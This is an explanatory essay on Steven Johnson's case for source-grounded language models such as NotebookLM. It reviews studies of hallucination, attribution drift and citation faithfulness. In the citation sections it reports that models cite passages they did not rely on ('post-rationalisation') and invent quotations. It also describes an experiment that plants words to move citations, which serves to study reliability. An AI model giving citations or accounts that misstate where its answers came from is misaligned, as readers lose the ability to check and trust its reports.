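# Steven Johnson on source grounding as a route to trustworthy language models

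## The trust question of 2022 and Johnson's answer to it

Steven Johnson writes about science, technology and the history of innovation. His fourteen books include *The Ghost Map* and *Where Good Ideas Come From*, and the ASU+GSV Summit's page *Steven Johnson* also lists two television series and a post as contributing writer at the New York Times Magazine. In April 2022 the magazine published Johnson and Iziev's *A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?* (2022), a feature of almost ten thousand words on large language models. Johnson wrote the text. A few months later he began helping Google build NotebookLM, a research tool that the company renamed Gemini Notebook in July 2026. He has since argued that a language model becomes more trustworthy when it answers from documents the user has chosen and cites the passages it used, an approach he calls source grounding.

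### How a model writes, and where its information comes from

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. In training, software gives the network a stretch of real prose, and the network ranks the words that might follow. Johnson's example in the feature is a sentence that breaks off just before the word "paragraph". Early in training, the network's top guesses are nonsense such as "satellite" or "puppy", and "paragraph" is perhaps thousands of places down the list. The software then strengthens the connections that favoured the right word and weakens those that favoured the wrong ones. After enough rounds, the network can produce whole essays one word at a time, adding each new word to the text from which it predicts the next. Johnson tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on roughly 700 gigabytes of text from the web and digitised books.

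No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Training favours the word that came next in the text, and since much of what people write is true, the likely continuation is often true. But when the training text doesn't contain the relevant fact, the network still produces a fluent continuation. Researchers call the result a hallucination, a statement that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported by the sources the model was given.

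*You Exist In The Long Context* (Johnson, 2024) compares a model's two stores of information to long-term and short-term memory. The long-term store, parametric memory, is what the network absorbed in training and holds in its numerical weights, or parameters. The short-term store is the context window, the text a model can take into account while answering, including the question, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but its context window held only about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or some 1,500 words. Johnson compares it to Henry Molaison, a patient who kept most of his old memories after brain surgery in 1953 but could form almost no new ones. Two years after the feature, Google had a version of its Gemini model with a window of two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words. Johnson thinks the public has paid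 too little attention to that growth, and his later views on trust depend on it.

### What the feature meant by trust

Johnson's question about trust was practical. In 2022, a person with a complicated question typed keywords into Google and read through the links. If the enthusiasts were right, people would soon ask a language model instead and accept its answer, and the models might replace search engines and Wikipedia as the default place to look things up. The question was therefore primarily whether readers could rely on a model's answer as they would on a reference work.

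Johnson kept the question of trust separate from the dispute over whether the models understand anything. In 2021 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had joined Timnit Gebru and others in calling them "stochastic parrots", software that uses chance to remix human sentences. In the feature, Bender attributes the recent gains to hardware, software and the economics of very large data sets, and to a tech culture that lets companies get away with building on uncurated text. (She answered the piece at length in *On NYT Magazine on AI* (2022).) Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, tells Johnson that GPT-3 is an impressive pastiche machine with no grasp of the underlying ideas. Johnson was more impressed by it than either of them. But the question of trust can be considered separately, because a system without understanding could still be reliable if it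 repeated only true sentences, and one with real understanding could still mislead people.

Johnson tested GPT-3's reliability by asking it for an essay about Antoine De Machelet, a Belgian chemist and political philosopher he had made up. GPT-3 returned an orderly biography in which De Machelet was born in Ghent on October 2, 1798, and became known for his work on the conservation of energy. Johnson had also asked for an essay on metafiction in Italo Calvino's novels, and GPT-3 wrote a competent one that correctly described how *If on a winter's night a traveler* keeps interrupting its reader. The two essays were equally assured and detailed, so a reader who knew neither subject couldn't have told from the text alone which one was accurate. A single prompt built on a false premise can't establish how often GPT-3 went wrong on honest questions, and Johnson didn't claim that it could.

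Better models could make invented details harder to notice. In *The Writing On The Wall*, a post in his newsletter Adjacent Possible, Johnson compared how GPT-2 and GPT-3 continued the opening of an old New Yorker profile of Ernest Hemingway. GPT-2 produced "a puddle of red gravy" in the front yard. GPT-3 wrote a believable account of a trip to New York, with breakfast at the Algonquin and an evening at the Stork Club. Johnson saw this as clear progress and added that the details were presumably invented.

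### The other worries

The De Machelet test illustrates the worry about fabrication, but the feature contains at least four other worries, which would need different remedies.

One trust problem comes from the training data. To collect enough text, developers scrape the wider web, which contains a great deal of prejudice and misinformation. Johnson reports that models could produce openly racist language, conspiracy theories and life-threatening answers to basic health questions. Meredith Whittaker, a founder of the watchdog group AI Now, calls the training material "the congealed detritus of our online data" and sees no other way to build such models. This problem is nearly the reverse of hallucination, as in the De Machelet case, where the training text contained nothing to reproduce. A model that repeats a slur or a quack remedy may be reproducing its training text accurately.

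Johnson also worried about opacity. A user can see what goes into a deep-learning system and what comes out, but it is very hard to say why the system produced that output and not another. Johnson gives this as one reason the argument about understanding had gone on so long. Some people thought higher-level comprehension was emerging inside the network, others thought it impossible in principle, and nobody could look inside to settle it. Opacity also meant that ordinary readers who doubted an answer could not examine the reasons for it.

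Johnson also raises the question of whose values a model learns. In June 2021, OpenAI had published PALMS, a method that gave GPT-3 extra training on a small set of texts that people had written or selected to treat sensitive topics properly. One before-and-after example used the question of why so many prisoners in America are Black and brown. The original GPT-3 opened with a callous joke and invented a prison record for itself. After the extra training, it gave a sober answer about slavery, inherited poverty and disadvantage. Johnson agreed with this answer at first. On a second reading, he noticed that it rested on some founding premises of critical race theory, which he thought close to the truth but which a large share of Americans vehemently reject. OpenAI described PALMS as adapting the model to "society", and Johnson objects that society has no single set of values to adapt it to.

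That leads to the question of who decides, which takes up much of the piece. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, legally subordinate to the nonprofit, and capped the returns of its first investors at a hundred times their money. Its charter promised to benefit all of humanity, but Johnson found no concrete account of who would define the benefit, apart from the company's own executives and board. Sam Altman, who led OpenAI, liked the idea of some form of direct democracy and had no mechanism to describe. The critics in the piece want quite different things here:

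- Marcus proposes an international research effort on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory.
- Bender argues that without democratically governed regulation the systems will mostly reflect the values of Silicon Valley, whatever else their makers try to teach them.
- Whittaker rejects the framing, and asks why anybody needs to build these models and why that choice was "so quickly foreclosed".

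The question "should we trust what it says?" was about both the accuracy of a single answer and the legitimacy of the company behind the model. Johnson's later work deals far more with accuracy than with legitimacy.

### From the magazine to Google Labs

In Freethink's *Google AI exec*, the transcript of a public conversation in May 2025, Johnson recounts that he first pitched the article to the Times as a story about OpenAI's unusual corporate structure. He got access to GPT-3 in October 2021 only because he felt he ought to know how it worked, and using it reminded him of first seeing the web. The corporate structure became one theme of a much larger essay. The reception was hostile, and people on Twitter wrote that he had fallen for the hype. He calls the period "kind of a low point in my career".

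Clay Bavor and Josh Woodward of Google Labs, the company's division for experimental products, took it differently. They knew Johnson's earlier writing on software for thinking and asked whether he would like to help build the research tool he had wanted for most of his life. In the Wired column *Google's NotebookLM Aims to Be the Ultimate Writing Assistant*, Levy (2023) dates the first email to May 2022 and adds that Google was already working on something similar. Johnson joined that summer as a part-time "visiting scholar". At first the engineers mostly watched how a professional author works. Gartenberg (2025) reports in *The inside story of building NotebookLM* that four or five people working part-time had a prototype in six weeks. By July 2023 Johnson was signing Google's announcements as editorial director of Google Labs, a title he still held in August 2026.

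After taking the new job, Johnson told readers in *Project Tailwind*, his Adjacent Possible post of May 2023, that he had stopped writing journalism about contemporary technology for other outlets, to avoid concerns about a conflict of interest. He would still discuss the Google tool in the newsletter, but only in posts that went to every subscriber, not in paid ones. This was a decent arrangement, but it doesn't make his later writing independent. He wrote the 2022 feature as a reporter, before Google approached him, whereas he has written about source grounding as someone who helps make the product. That writing is good evidence of what he believes and what the team set out to build, but much weaker evidence that the product works.

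### "Source-grounded AI"

Google announced Project Tailwind, later renamed NotebookLM, at its developer conference in May 2023. Johnson first described the idea publicly in a post that day, writing that the team called its approach "source-grounded AI". Language models hallucinate, and their training data, however vast, is the same for everybody. Tailwind would let users choose a set of documents as trusted sources, which the model would then use "as a kind of ground truth". Johnson wanted the model to be more like an efficient research assistant than "an all-knowing oracle" or a virtual friend. He tried it on a file of personal notes going back almost twenty years. He could ask whether he had ever written about nineteenth-century urban planning and get a summary that combined several notes, with citations to the originals.

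In source grounding, the user selects documents, and the software places their text in the model's context window along with the question. If the collection is too big to fit, the software can first search it for relevant passages and supply only those, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model then writes its answer with that text in its context. Johnson uses "source grounding" and "RAG" almost interchangeably, though RAG can run over any collection, including one the user didn't select and has never seen. The model still needs its parametric memory to write a sentence, and Levy observed that NotebookLM's answers reflected Gemini's general knowledge as well as the uploaded sources.

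In the newsletter post that accompanied the feature, Johnson had originally wished for a version of GPT-3 trained only on everything he had read and written. That would have stored his library in the model's parameters, where nobody could trace a claim back to a page. Putting the library in the context window instead keeps the original text intact alongside the answer. The early product showed relevant quotations from the sources with each response, and after launch the team added inline citations that link to the supporting passage.

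Johnson has kept to the idea since. In September 2026, in *Introducing Expert Intelligence*, Johnson (2026) again contrasted a "guide" to human-written knowledge with an oracle. Announcing the tool's new name that year in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, Woodward (2026) said more than 30 million people and 600,000 organisations used it.

### The argument in three premises

Johnson has never laid the argument out step by step. What follows is a reconstruction from his posts, essays and interviews.

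1. A model reports what is in the documents supplied to it more accurately than it reports what it recalls from training.
2. Citations let a reader check the answer against the original passages.
3. Users can choose documents that deserve their trust.

If all three hold, an answer drawn from chosen documents, with citations, deserves more trust than one from parametric memory alone. Johnson doesn't say such answers are always right.

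Johnson has stated the first premise more firmly over time. In *Introducing NotebookLM*, Martin and Johnson (2023) wrote that source grounding "does seem to reduce" the risk of hallucination, but still told users to check responses against their sources. By 2024 Johnson was writing that models are "far less likely to hallucinate" about text in the context window, and that Ted Chiang's description of them as a "blurry JPEG" of the web fits only parametric memory. In 2026 he wrote simply that grounding reduces hallucination. He stated the second premise most directly in the Freethink conversation, where he said that the tool points to the passage it used "so that you can trust, you can fact check". The third premise appears from the Tailwind post onward in the phrase "trusted sources". In *Expert Intelligence*, Johnson and Houghteling (2026) extended it to published books, with more than 100,000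 titles that people can add to their notebooks after buying them.

The first premise is meant to keep the model's answer faithful to the document. The second covers cases where the first fails, since a reader who can open the cited passage can catch the mistake. The third gives the reader reason to believe the document itself. Suppose Johnson had asked about De Machelet with a good biographical dictionary of Belgian scientists as the source. On Johnson's argument, the model should have answered from the dictionary and reported that it contains no such person. If the model had described the chemist from Ghent anyway, a reader who followed the citation would have found no entry. The reader would also have had reason to trust the dictionary, having chosen it for its reliability.

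## Whether supplying documents reduces hallucination

Johnson's first premise is that a model reports what is in a supplied document more accurately than what it recalls from training. There is good reason to expect this from how the models work, and Johnson has tried it on his own books. But there is less measured evidence for it than his confidence suggests, and the main study tested a slightly different claim.

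### From an uploaded file to an answer

A tool like NotebookLM extracts the text of the uploaded documents. For each question, it can give the model the full text or only the passages that best match the question. It puts this text in the model's context window along with the question and standing instructions that the user doesn't see, and the model predicts each word of its answer from everything in the window.

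Supplying documents doesn't change the model's weights, although using the tool can feel like talking to an AI trained on your own files. Johnson explained in a 2023 newsletter post that the text sits only in short-term memory and that the software wipes it when the conversation moves on.

Searching for relevant passages and loading whole documents can go wrong in different ways, although Johnson treats RAG and source grounding as the same thing in his 2024 essay. If the search ranks the crucial passage too low, the model never receives it, and the answer can be wrong even if the model handles the text it did receive perfectly. Loading whole documents removes that risk, but it needs a large context window and gives the model far more text to sort through.

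NotebookLM has probably always done some searching, since it has to select from any text that doesn't fit in the model's context window. In 2023 it accepted ten sources of up to 50,000 words each, more than Google's models of the time could hold at once. Johnson's *In The Context Of Long Context*, the Adjacent Possible newsletter post that accompanied the 2024 essay, puts the window at 1.5 million words and adds that "various other tricks" let the tool effectively handle 25 million.

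### Why supplied text is easier to get right

One example Johnson gives is a question about a company's 2024 marketing budget. A model trained on public text has never encountered the figure, so without the document it can only decline to answer or guess. Putting the budget in the context window makes the figure part of the input. When the model predicts the next word, a mechanism called attention scores the earlier words for relevance and draws most heavily on those with high scores, so the model can find the figure and copy it.

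Recall from training is much less direct, even for facts that appeared in the training text. Each passage shifted many weights very slightly, and later passages shifted the same weights again, so the weights don't contain the original sentences. A fact that appeared thousands of times will usually survive this, but one from a single obscure page may leave almost no trace or blend with similar facts about somebody else.

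Science fiction writer Ted Chiang's "blurry JPEG" comparison fits this kind of memory well. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail, and the software that opens it fills the gaps with an approximation. Johnson instead calls NotebookLM "a high-resolution snapshot of your documents". He is right about the input, since the words in the window are exact. But the model still uses its trained weights to generate every word of the answer. The weights determine how it interprets the question and which passages it draws on. When the supplied text doesn't contain an answer, the model may still favour a plausible continuation over saying that the answer is missing.

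A model can have a source in its context window and still invent freely around it, as the text adventure that opens Johnson's essay shows. The player is Joseph Faurot, a New York detective solving a burglary with fingerprints in 1911. To make the game, Johnson gave Gemini 1.5 Pro text from his history book *The Infernal Machine* and a 400-word prompt. The prompt told the model to keep to the historical facts while letting the player explore, so the model had to improvise scenes that aren't in the book. Johnson played more than a dozen times and found the game remarkably true to the central facts, which is an impressive result.

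Johnson wanted invention in the game, but he said in the Freethink conversation that the aim for NotebookLM was to get the model to "stick to the facts in this material". A model does this because its training and instructions favour it, but nothing in the mechanism prevents it from writing a sentence that the sources don't support.

### Johnson's test on an unpublished book

Much of the 2024 essay is about how quickly the context window grew. Johnson estimates, using a rumoured size for GPT-4, that the leading models' parametric memory took four years to grow about a thousandfold, while the context window took two. This growth explains why grounding a model in whole books became practical, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, because a model could hold a million words and still misreport them.

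On accuracy, Johnson points to "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model has to answer a question about one fact buried in a very large body of text. He also ran a more demanding test in early 2024, giving an early long-context version of Gemini the full manuscript of the then-unpublished *The Infernal Machine*. He asked it for four places, with direct quotations, where the book builds suspense by alluding to a future event without revealing what it is.

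Johnson was pleased with all four answers and prints the first. Gemini quoted a passage from the preface about a cheap suitcase in the basement of the New York police headquarters and the sound of a ticking clock. The passage never mentions a bomb, but Gemini connected the suitcase to the bombing of the building, which comes some two hundred pages later.

Using an unpublished book strengthens the test, because Gemini couldn't have memorised the wording in training and the verbatim quotation must have come from the context window. Few people could judge the answer better than the book's author. Johnson concedes that some of the historical events were surely in the training data, so the link to the bombing is slightly weaker evidence than the quotation. The test shows that a 2024 model could use a whole book, including connections between distant parts of it.

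Johnson's example can't show how often a model supplied with documents goes wrong. It is a single question about a book he knew intimately, and he chose which example to print. The text also contained good answers to the question, as the texts in needle-in-a-haystack tests do. GPT-3, by contrast, invented its Belgian chemist in response to a question that had no true answer. A good test for hallucination would include many questions like that, where the right response is that the documents don't contain an answer.

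Johnson's wording had nevertheless become much firmer by then, and the 2024 essay omits the advice to fact-check that he and Martin gave in 2023. The change is partly justified, because NotebookLM had since moved to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which handled long texts much better. But Johnson gives no error rate in either piece, with or without documents.

### A test on 300 documents about TikTok

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) measured the error rates of AI tools answering a reporter's questions about a set of documents. They assembled 300 documents on the American legal fight over banning TikTok: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five queries. The broadest asked for the dominant arguments for a ban, and the narrowest asked for the arguments in one court case point by point, with page numbers for the testimony. They put each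 query to each tool with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT accepted at most 100 per project, so they tested it only with 10 and 100. One of the three researchers checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence.

| Tool (July–August 2025) | How it handled the documents | Responses | With a hallucination | Average number in each faulty response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | Retrieval | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
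| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Everything in the window | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | Retrieval, with citations | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

The paper's results section swaps the ChatGPT and Gemini counts, giving 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini. This is almost certainly a slip, because the methods section gives ChatGPT only ten responses. The severity figures also support the table's counts. Hagar and colleagues rated five hallucinations, or 14% of the total, "alarming", which implies about 36 hallucinations. The counts in the table multiply out to exactly 36, and the swapped ones to 31. The percentage for both tools is 40% either way.

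Most of the errors were ones of interpretation, unlike the De Machelet error. The tools added confident remarks about the documents, for instance that an article was "written for a general audience", when nothing in the text indicated it. They also turned attributed opinions into statements of fact, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift. A senator's opinion at a hearing, for example, would become an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. There were also several fabricated quotations, and in one case ChatGPT presented a TikTok ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim absent from the document it cited.

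Attribution drift is an awkward error for source grounding because every word of the claim may come from the source, and the senator may even be right, but the document supports only the claim that the senator said it. A reader who checks names and dates will find nothing wrong, and a reporter who prints the sentence will have presented one side's argument as fact. All three tools, including NotebookLM, made this kind of error.

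The difference between 13% and 40% is fairly weak evidence that NotebookLM produces fewer faulty responses. If the twelve faulty responses had fallen at random among the forty, NotebookLM would have had two or fewer of them about 7% of the time. The responses also weren't independent. ChatGPT and Gemini both failed at every collection size on one query, which asked them to compare a court decision with a Washington Post article, and that query accounts for half of their ten faulty responses. Hagar and colleagues describe their findings as directional and say the sample can't establish precise error rates. A second annotator would also have helped, because whether a sentence over-interprets a document is often a matter of judgement.

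Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's better result to its retrieval and its citations. They acknowledge that they tested whole products, so they can't separate the effect of the model from that of how each product handles documents. ChatGPT also used retrieval and did no better than Gemini, so retrieval alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Gemini's result raises doubts about Johnson's emphasis on long context. In the largest condition, Gemini had all 300 documents, about 923,000 tokens, in its context window, and its rate of faulty responses across the whole test was three times NotebookLM's. It also failed the comparison query with only ten documents, so the volume of text can't be the whole problem.

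The study's main limitation as a test of Johnson's premise is that all three tools had the documents, so it has no ungrounded system to compare them with. It shows that a model can have the right text and still misreport it, but not how the same model would have done without the documents.

Measuring whether documents reduce hallucination would require asking the same model the same questions with and without them, and deciding what counts as an error. Hagar and colleagues counted statements that the documents didn't support, but some of those may be true. For example, a Washington Post article probably is written for a general audience. A model answering from memory has no documents to go beyond, so the only fair standard for both conditions is whether each statement is true. By that standard, the 13% for NotebookLM could overstate how often its answers contained something false.

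### Whether answers rest "entirely" on the sources

Johnson wrote in February 2024 that NotebookLM could answer questions "based entirely on the source materials you've uploaded". Albrecht-Crane, who teaches writing at Utah Valley University, calls this inaccurate in *Thinking Smarter, not Harder?* (2025), arguing that a model's summary always mixes the supplied text with patterns from training, in proportions that are hard to predict or control.

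Taken literally, the word "entirely" is wrong, for the reasons above. Johnson presumably meant that the facts in an answer come from the sources, which can be true of a particular answer, but the design doesn't guarantee it. The 2023 launch announcement by Martin and Johnson invited a similar misreading by assuring users that the model could see only their own uploads. That described which files the model could access, but the model still had what it had learned in training.

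Albrecht-Crane's main example is worse than anything Hagar and colleagues describe for NotebookLM. She uploaded a 2006 book chapter by Bradley Dilger, who criticises "extreme usability", the drive to make products so quick and easy that people use them without understanding them. NotebookLM returned a summary in which Dilger "suggests that extreme usability is crucial" for coping with modern technology. When she asked it to include the critical parts of his argument, it still presented him as embracing the idea.

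One plausible explanation is the training data. Most writing about usability treats it as a good thing, so the model would be more likely to produce a summary that does the same. Alternatively, the model may have attributed to Dilger a view he describes in order to attack it, which would be a severe case of attribution drift. A retrieval failure seems less likely, because the chapter is 23 pages long and, by Albrecht-Crane's figures, the tool could take in about 1,500 pages per query.

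When she repeated the experiment later, NotebookLM "did much better". She doesn't know whether Google had updated the model or perhaps trained it on users' data, which the company says it doesn't do. The improvement could also be due to chance, since these systems usually choose their words with some randomness and can answer the same request differently. So the example shows that a grounded tool can reverse an author's argument, but not how often this happens.

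Albrecht-Crane's general account of how models summarise is harder to accept. She writes that they don't really summarise a text but compress it, essentially reducing it to its most frequent words and extracting the sentences that score as most important. That is a fair description of older "extractive" software, but a model like Gemini has no such step. It generates a summary word by word, with the source text in its context window. Johnson's suitcase example also counts against her account, because a procedure that picked out frequent words could not have connected a ticking sound in the preface with an explosion two hundred pages later. She does add that newer methods produce new sentences and draw on the model's training to do so. This part of her account holds up, and it is the part her objection to "entirely" depends on.

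She also mentions, almost in passing, a case that bears on the premise. NotebookLM can turn documents into Audio Overviews, podcast-style conversations between two synthetic hosts. As a joke, a Reddit user uploaded a PDF of two childish words repeated a thousand times, and got back an earnest discussion of nearly ten minutes. The source contained essentially nothing, but the format called for a conversation, so the model produced one. In a written chat, a model can at least reply that the sources don't cover a question, but it has much less room to do so when it has to fill a fixed format.

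### Newer versions of the tool

These tests covered 2025 products, so their error rates shouldn't be read as current. NotebookLM moved to Gemini 3.5 in June 2026, as Ars Technica's *Gemini 3.5 and Antigravity come to Google NotebookLM* (2026) reported. The update Woodward announced in July also lets the tool write and run code on the user's sources. If someone uploads a spreadsheet and asks for an average, a program can calculate it, so the model no longer has to predict the digits. That should remove a class of numerical mistakes, as long as the model writes the right program. It would help much less with attribution drift or misread arguments, which don't involve calculation.

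Google was still trying to reduce hallucination that August. One of its researchers was developing a newer form of retrieval to make it less common when businesses search their own documents. The researcher told Google Cloud that people's expectations of AI were still far out of line with its real abilities.

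## Whether citations make answers checkable

A grounded model still makes mistakes, so Johnson's argument depends heavily on his second premise, that citations let a reader check an answer against the original passages. Citations make checking much easier, but people open few of them. In experiments, people have also trusted an answer more when it had citations, even bad ones.

### From the marker to the passage

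Google added inline citations to NotebookLM in June 2024, and Johnson described them that September on The Verge's podcast, The Vergecast. Statements in an answer carry a small marker. Hovering over the marker shows the source passage, and clicking it opens the document inside the app. This is more convenient than the usual web links, which often leave the reader to search the page for the relevant sentence. Eight of the nine AI chat systems compared in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) gave web links.

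A citation that looks fine can still fail in several ways, and it helps to keep four questions apart:

- Does the cited passage exist?
- Does it support the claim?
- Did the model rely on it when it wrote the claim?
- Did anyone open it?

Source grounding makes the tool unlikely to cite a document that doesn't exist, because its links lead to text the user uploaded. An answer can still misquote a real document.

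It is harder to check whether a cited passage supports the claim. Suppose a user uploads a news report containing the sentence "Senator X called the app a danger" and asks about the app's risks. The answer says "The app is a danger", followed by a citation marker. The link works and the passage is about the right app, but it reports only what the senator said, so it doesn't support the claim. This is attribution drift again, and a reader who only glances at the passage could easily miss it because the word "danger" appears in both places.

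*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions, shows that a citation can lead to a real paper without supporting the claim. Its audit covered 4,649 citations that led to real papers. Only 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% didn't support it, though another grader put the last figure at 10.6%. The audit also found no detectable link between a wrong citation and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, so readers couldn't use an answer's general quality to guess which citations were bad. NotebookLM probably does better, because quoting an uploaded file is much easier than citing published papers on unsettled questions, but the fact that its links work isn't evidence that it does.

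### Whether the model used the passage it cites

Tiffany DeRewal, as quoted by Albrecht-Crane, made the harsher charge on the Critical AI blog in March 2025 that NotebookLM's inline citations "are mere pretenses". Albrecht-Crane's explanation is that they are guesses about which words or sentences in the retrieved text might be relevant.

Some research supports the charge. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish a correct citation, where the passage supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model relied on the passage. A model can generate an answer without relying on a passage and then cite one that seems to fit, which they call post-rationalisation. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the same possibility, in which the answer comes from parametric memory and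 the citation is plausible or even correct but played no part in producing it.

Nobody can see reliance directly, so researchers have to test for it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the earlier experiment with a small open model and better controls:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
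2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of those sentences and paste them onto the end of a passage the model didn't cite for it.
3. They run the same prompt again and see whether the citation moves to the altered passage.

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of an unrelated Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in its context window.

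The planted words moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a fourth set based on other web pages. The planted words were the only change to the model's input, so they must have caused the citations to move. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained further by rewarding correct final answers, and none of them cited more faithfully.

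These percentages measure how often a small piece of bait can move a citation, which isn't quite the share of everyday citations that are unfaithful. The model may have answered from memory even when the citation didn't move, and when it did move, the model may have been drawing on the planted words, which do contain some information about Ledger. The experiment tested a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, so it gives no rate for Gemini, but it does show that a citation marker isn't a reliable record of where an answer came from.

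How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the citation. A historian may write down a fact from memory and then look up the page number. The footnote is just as useful, because the reader can still check whether the passage supports the claim. So calling citations "mere pretenses" is too strong when their purpose is to help people check claims.

DeRewal's charge works much better as a warning against treating citations as an explanation of how the model produced its answer. Citations do little to reduce the opacity that worried Johnson in 2022. This can matter when a user replaces an outdated report with a corrected one. If the model had been drawing on its training data all along, it could repeat the old claim and cite the nearest passage in the new report. The risk should be greatest on well-known subjects, which the training data covers extensively, and small for a private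 budget or an unpublished manuscript.

### The cost of checking

Opening a citation takes seconds, but comparing the cited passage with the claim takes longer. A long answer may have dozens of citations, so most readers will check only some of them, if any.

Suppose an answer makes 20 cited claims, 3 of them wrong, and a reader checks 5 at random. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance of meeting at least one error is

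1 − C(17, 5) / C(20, 5) = 1 − 6,188 / 15,504 ≈ 60%.

If three of an answer's 20 claims are false, a reader who checks five at random has a 40% chance of finding no errors and a less than 1% chance of finding all three. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reader would need to check 12 claims. If only one claim is false, five checks have a 25% chance of finding it. Spot checks are a decent way to discover that a tool is bad, but they can't show that a particular answer is correct. These figures also depend on the reader recognising an error on seeing the cited passage, which attribution drift makes doubtful.

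When David Pierce, the host of The Vergecast, asked Johnson whether citations were enough, Johnson answered that they wouldn't be if the model were "hallucinating wildly". He then pointed to his team's quality reviews, which use many sample questions and documents, and said that accuracy was rising dramatically, but he gave no figures. His answer makes the second premise depend on the first, because citations are a good safeguard when errors are already rare. Readers have to take that rarity largely on trust.

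It is better to check the claims one intends to use than to check claims at random. A reporter who plans to print two sentences from a twenty-sentence answer can compare only those two with the sources. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) recommend something close to this in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, after testing NotebookLM and two other tools on 102 articles about a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. Their expert reviewers found the tools' syntheses largely accurate, though short on insight, but the paper still advises researchers to treat such a synthesis as "a list of claims to verify, not as a draft".

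Johnson also suggests using NotebookLM for some of the checking. A writer can upload a draft article with its factual sources and ask the tool to check the draft against them. It then marks statements as correct or potentially wrong, with links to the passages. This seems very useful for finding places to look, but the verdicts are also model output, and a model that turned a senator's opinion into a fact while writing could miss the same mistake while checking. The writer still has to open the links, including some for statements marked correct.

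### How often people look

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) directly measured citation checking in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted each answer. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations got random links from other people's questions.

Participants trusted answers with citations more. They trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones, but still more than those with none, and five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%, and more than half never checked any. Even a check could be shallow, since hovering over a marker showed only a web address. Those who checked tended to trust the answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret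 this as doubt leading people to check, but the result is a correlation, so checking may have led them to doubt.

A larger experiment was more discouraging. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links had as large an effect as valid ones.

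Ouyang and Narechania's participants had more reason to check, because they were told to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy. Yet even on ChatGPT, the system with the highest rates, they hovered over only roughly 22% of the references and clicked on roughly 12%. Their satisfaction ratings mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The study had only twelve participants, all undergraduates, so the exact rates don't mean much, but the pattern fits the larger studies.

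None of these experiments used NotebookLM, and there is reason to expect more checking there, because users chose the documents, often need them for work, and can see the cited passage by hovering over the citation. But the results undermine Johnson's step from being able to fact-check an answer to trusting it. Participants' trust rose without fact-checking, and it rose as much for broken links as for good ones, so the increase did not reflect the quality of the answer.

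### What an answer leaves out

A reader who opens every citation sees only the passages that support what the answer says. In the invented example, suppose the same news report also quotes an engineer who tested the app and found the senator's fears baseless. An answer could report that Senator X called the app a danger, cite the report accurately, and leave out the engineer. The reader would find every citation correct but still get a one-sided account.

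Johnson's favourite demonstration uses a notebook with nearly a million words of interviews from NASA's oral history project. On The Vergecast, he described asking it for a guide to every emotional or interpersonal moment in the interviews, with quotations and citations. It produced in about 45 seconds what he thought would have taken 40 hours by hand. Johnson can click through to confirm that each moment on the list is real, but the citations don't show which moments the list left out. Any omissions would hardly matter if he wanted ten good scenes for a documentary, but they would matter a great deal if he wanted to say that the astronauts rarely talked about fear.

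Finding omissions requires someone who knows the whole collection. Al Kalbani and colleagues chose the Spanish plume partly for this reason, since one of them had led a published review of the same 102 articles. They also found that the tools were bad at separating important articles from passing mentions. All three, including NotebookLM, identified the 18 articles that discussed the plume substantially, but they also classed between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. Readers can't tell from a citation alone whether the article is central to the subject or only mentions it in passing.

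### Audio Overviews

NotebookLM's synthetic podcasts are harder to check than its text answers because listeners have no passage to click. In Scientific American's *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?* (2024), Johnson recommended text for anyone who wants the most factual answer. He described the audio as more entertaining, "a little bit looser" and lacking citations.

Allison Parshall, an editor at the magazine, tried the feature on a dense physics paper about nuclear clocks, which had taken her days of work and conversations with about four scientists to understand. The first two thirds of the podcast were oversimplified but surprisingly accurate. Then the hosts spent two minutes on what Parshall calls nonsense, including some "Einstein stuff". Parshall could tell where it went wrong because she had just reported the story, but most listeners would be using the podcast because they hadn't read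 the paper.

Emily Bender, one of the critics in Johnson's 2022 feature, listened to an overview of one of her own linguistics papers. The hosts presented a small case study on Paresi-Haliti, a language of Brazil, as the experiment the paper was about. Bender objects that such a programme can get the emphasis wrong as well as the details, and that most listeners can't tell. Citations would only partly help, since a real passage might support each remark about Paresi-Haliti.

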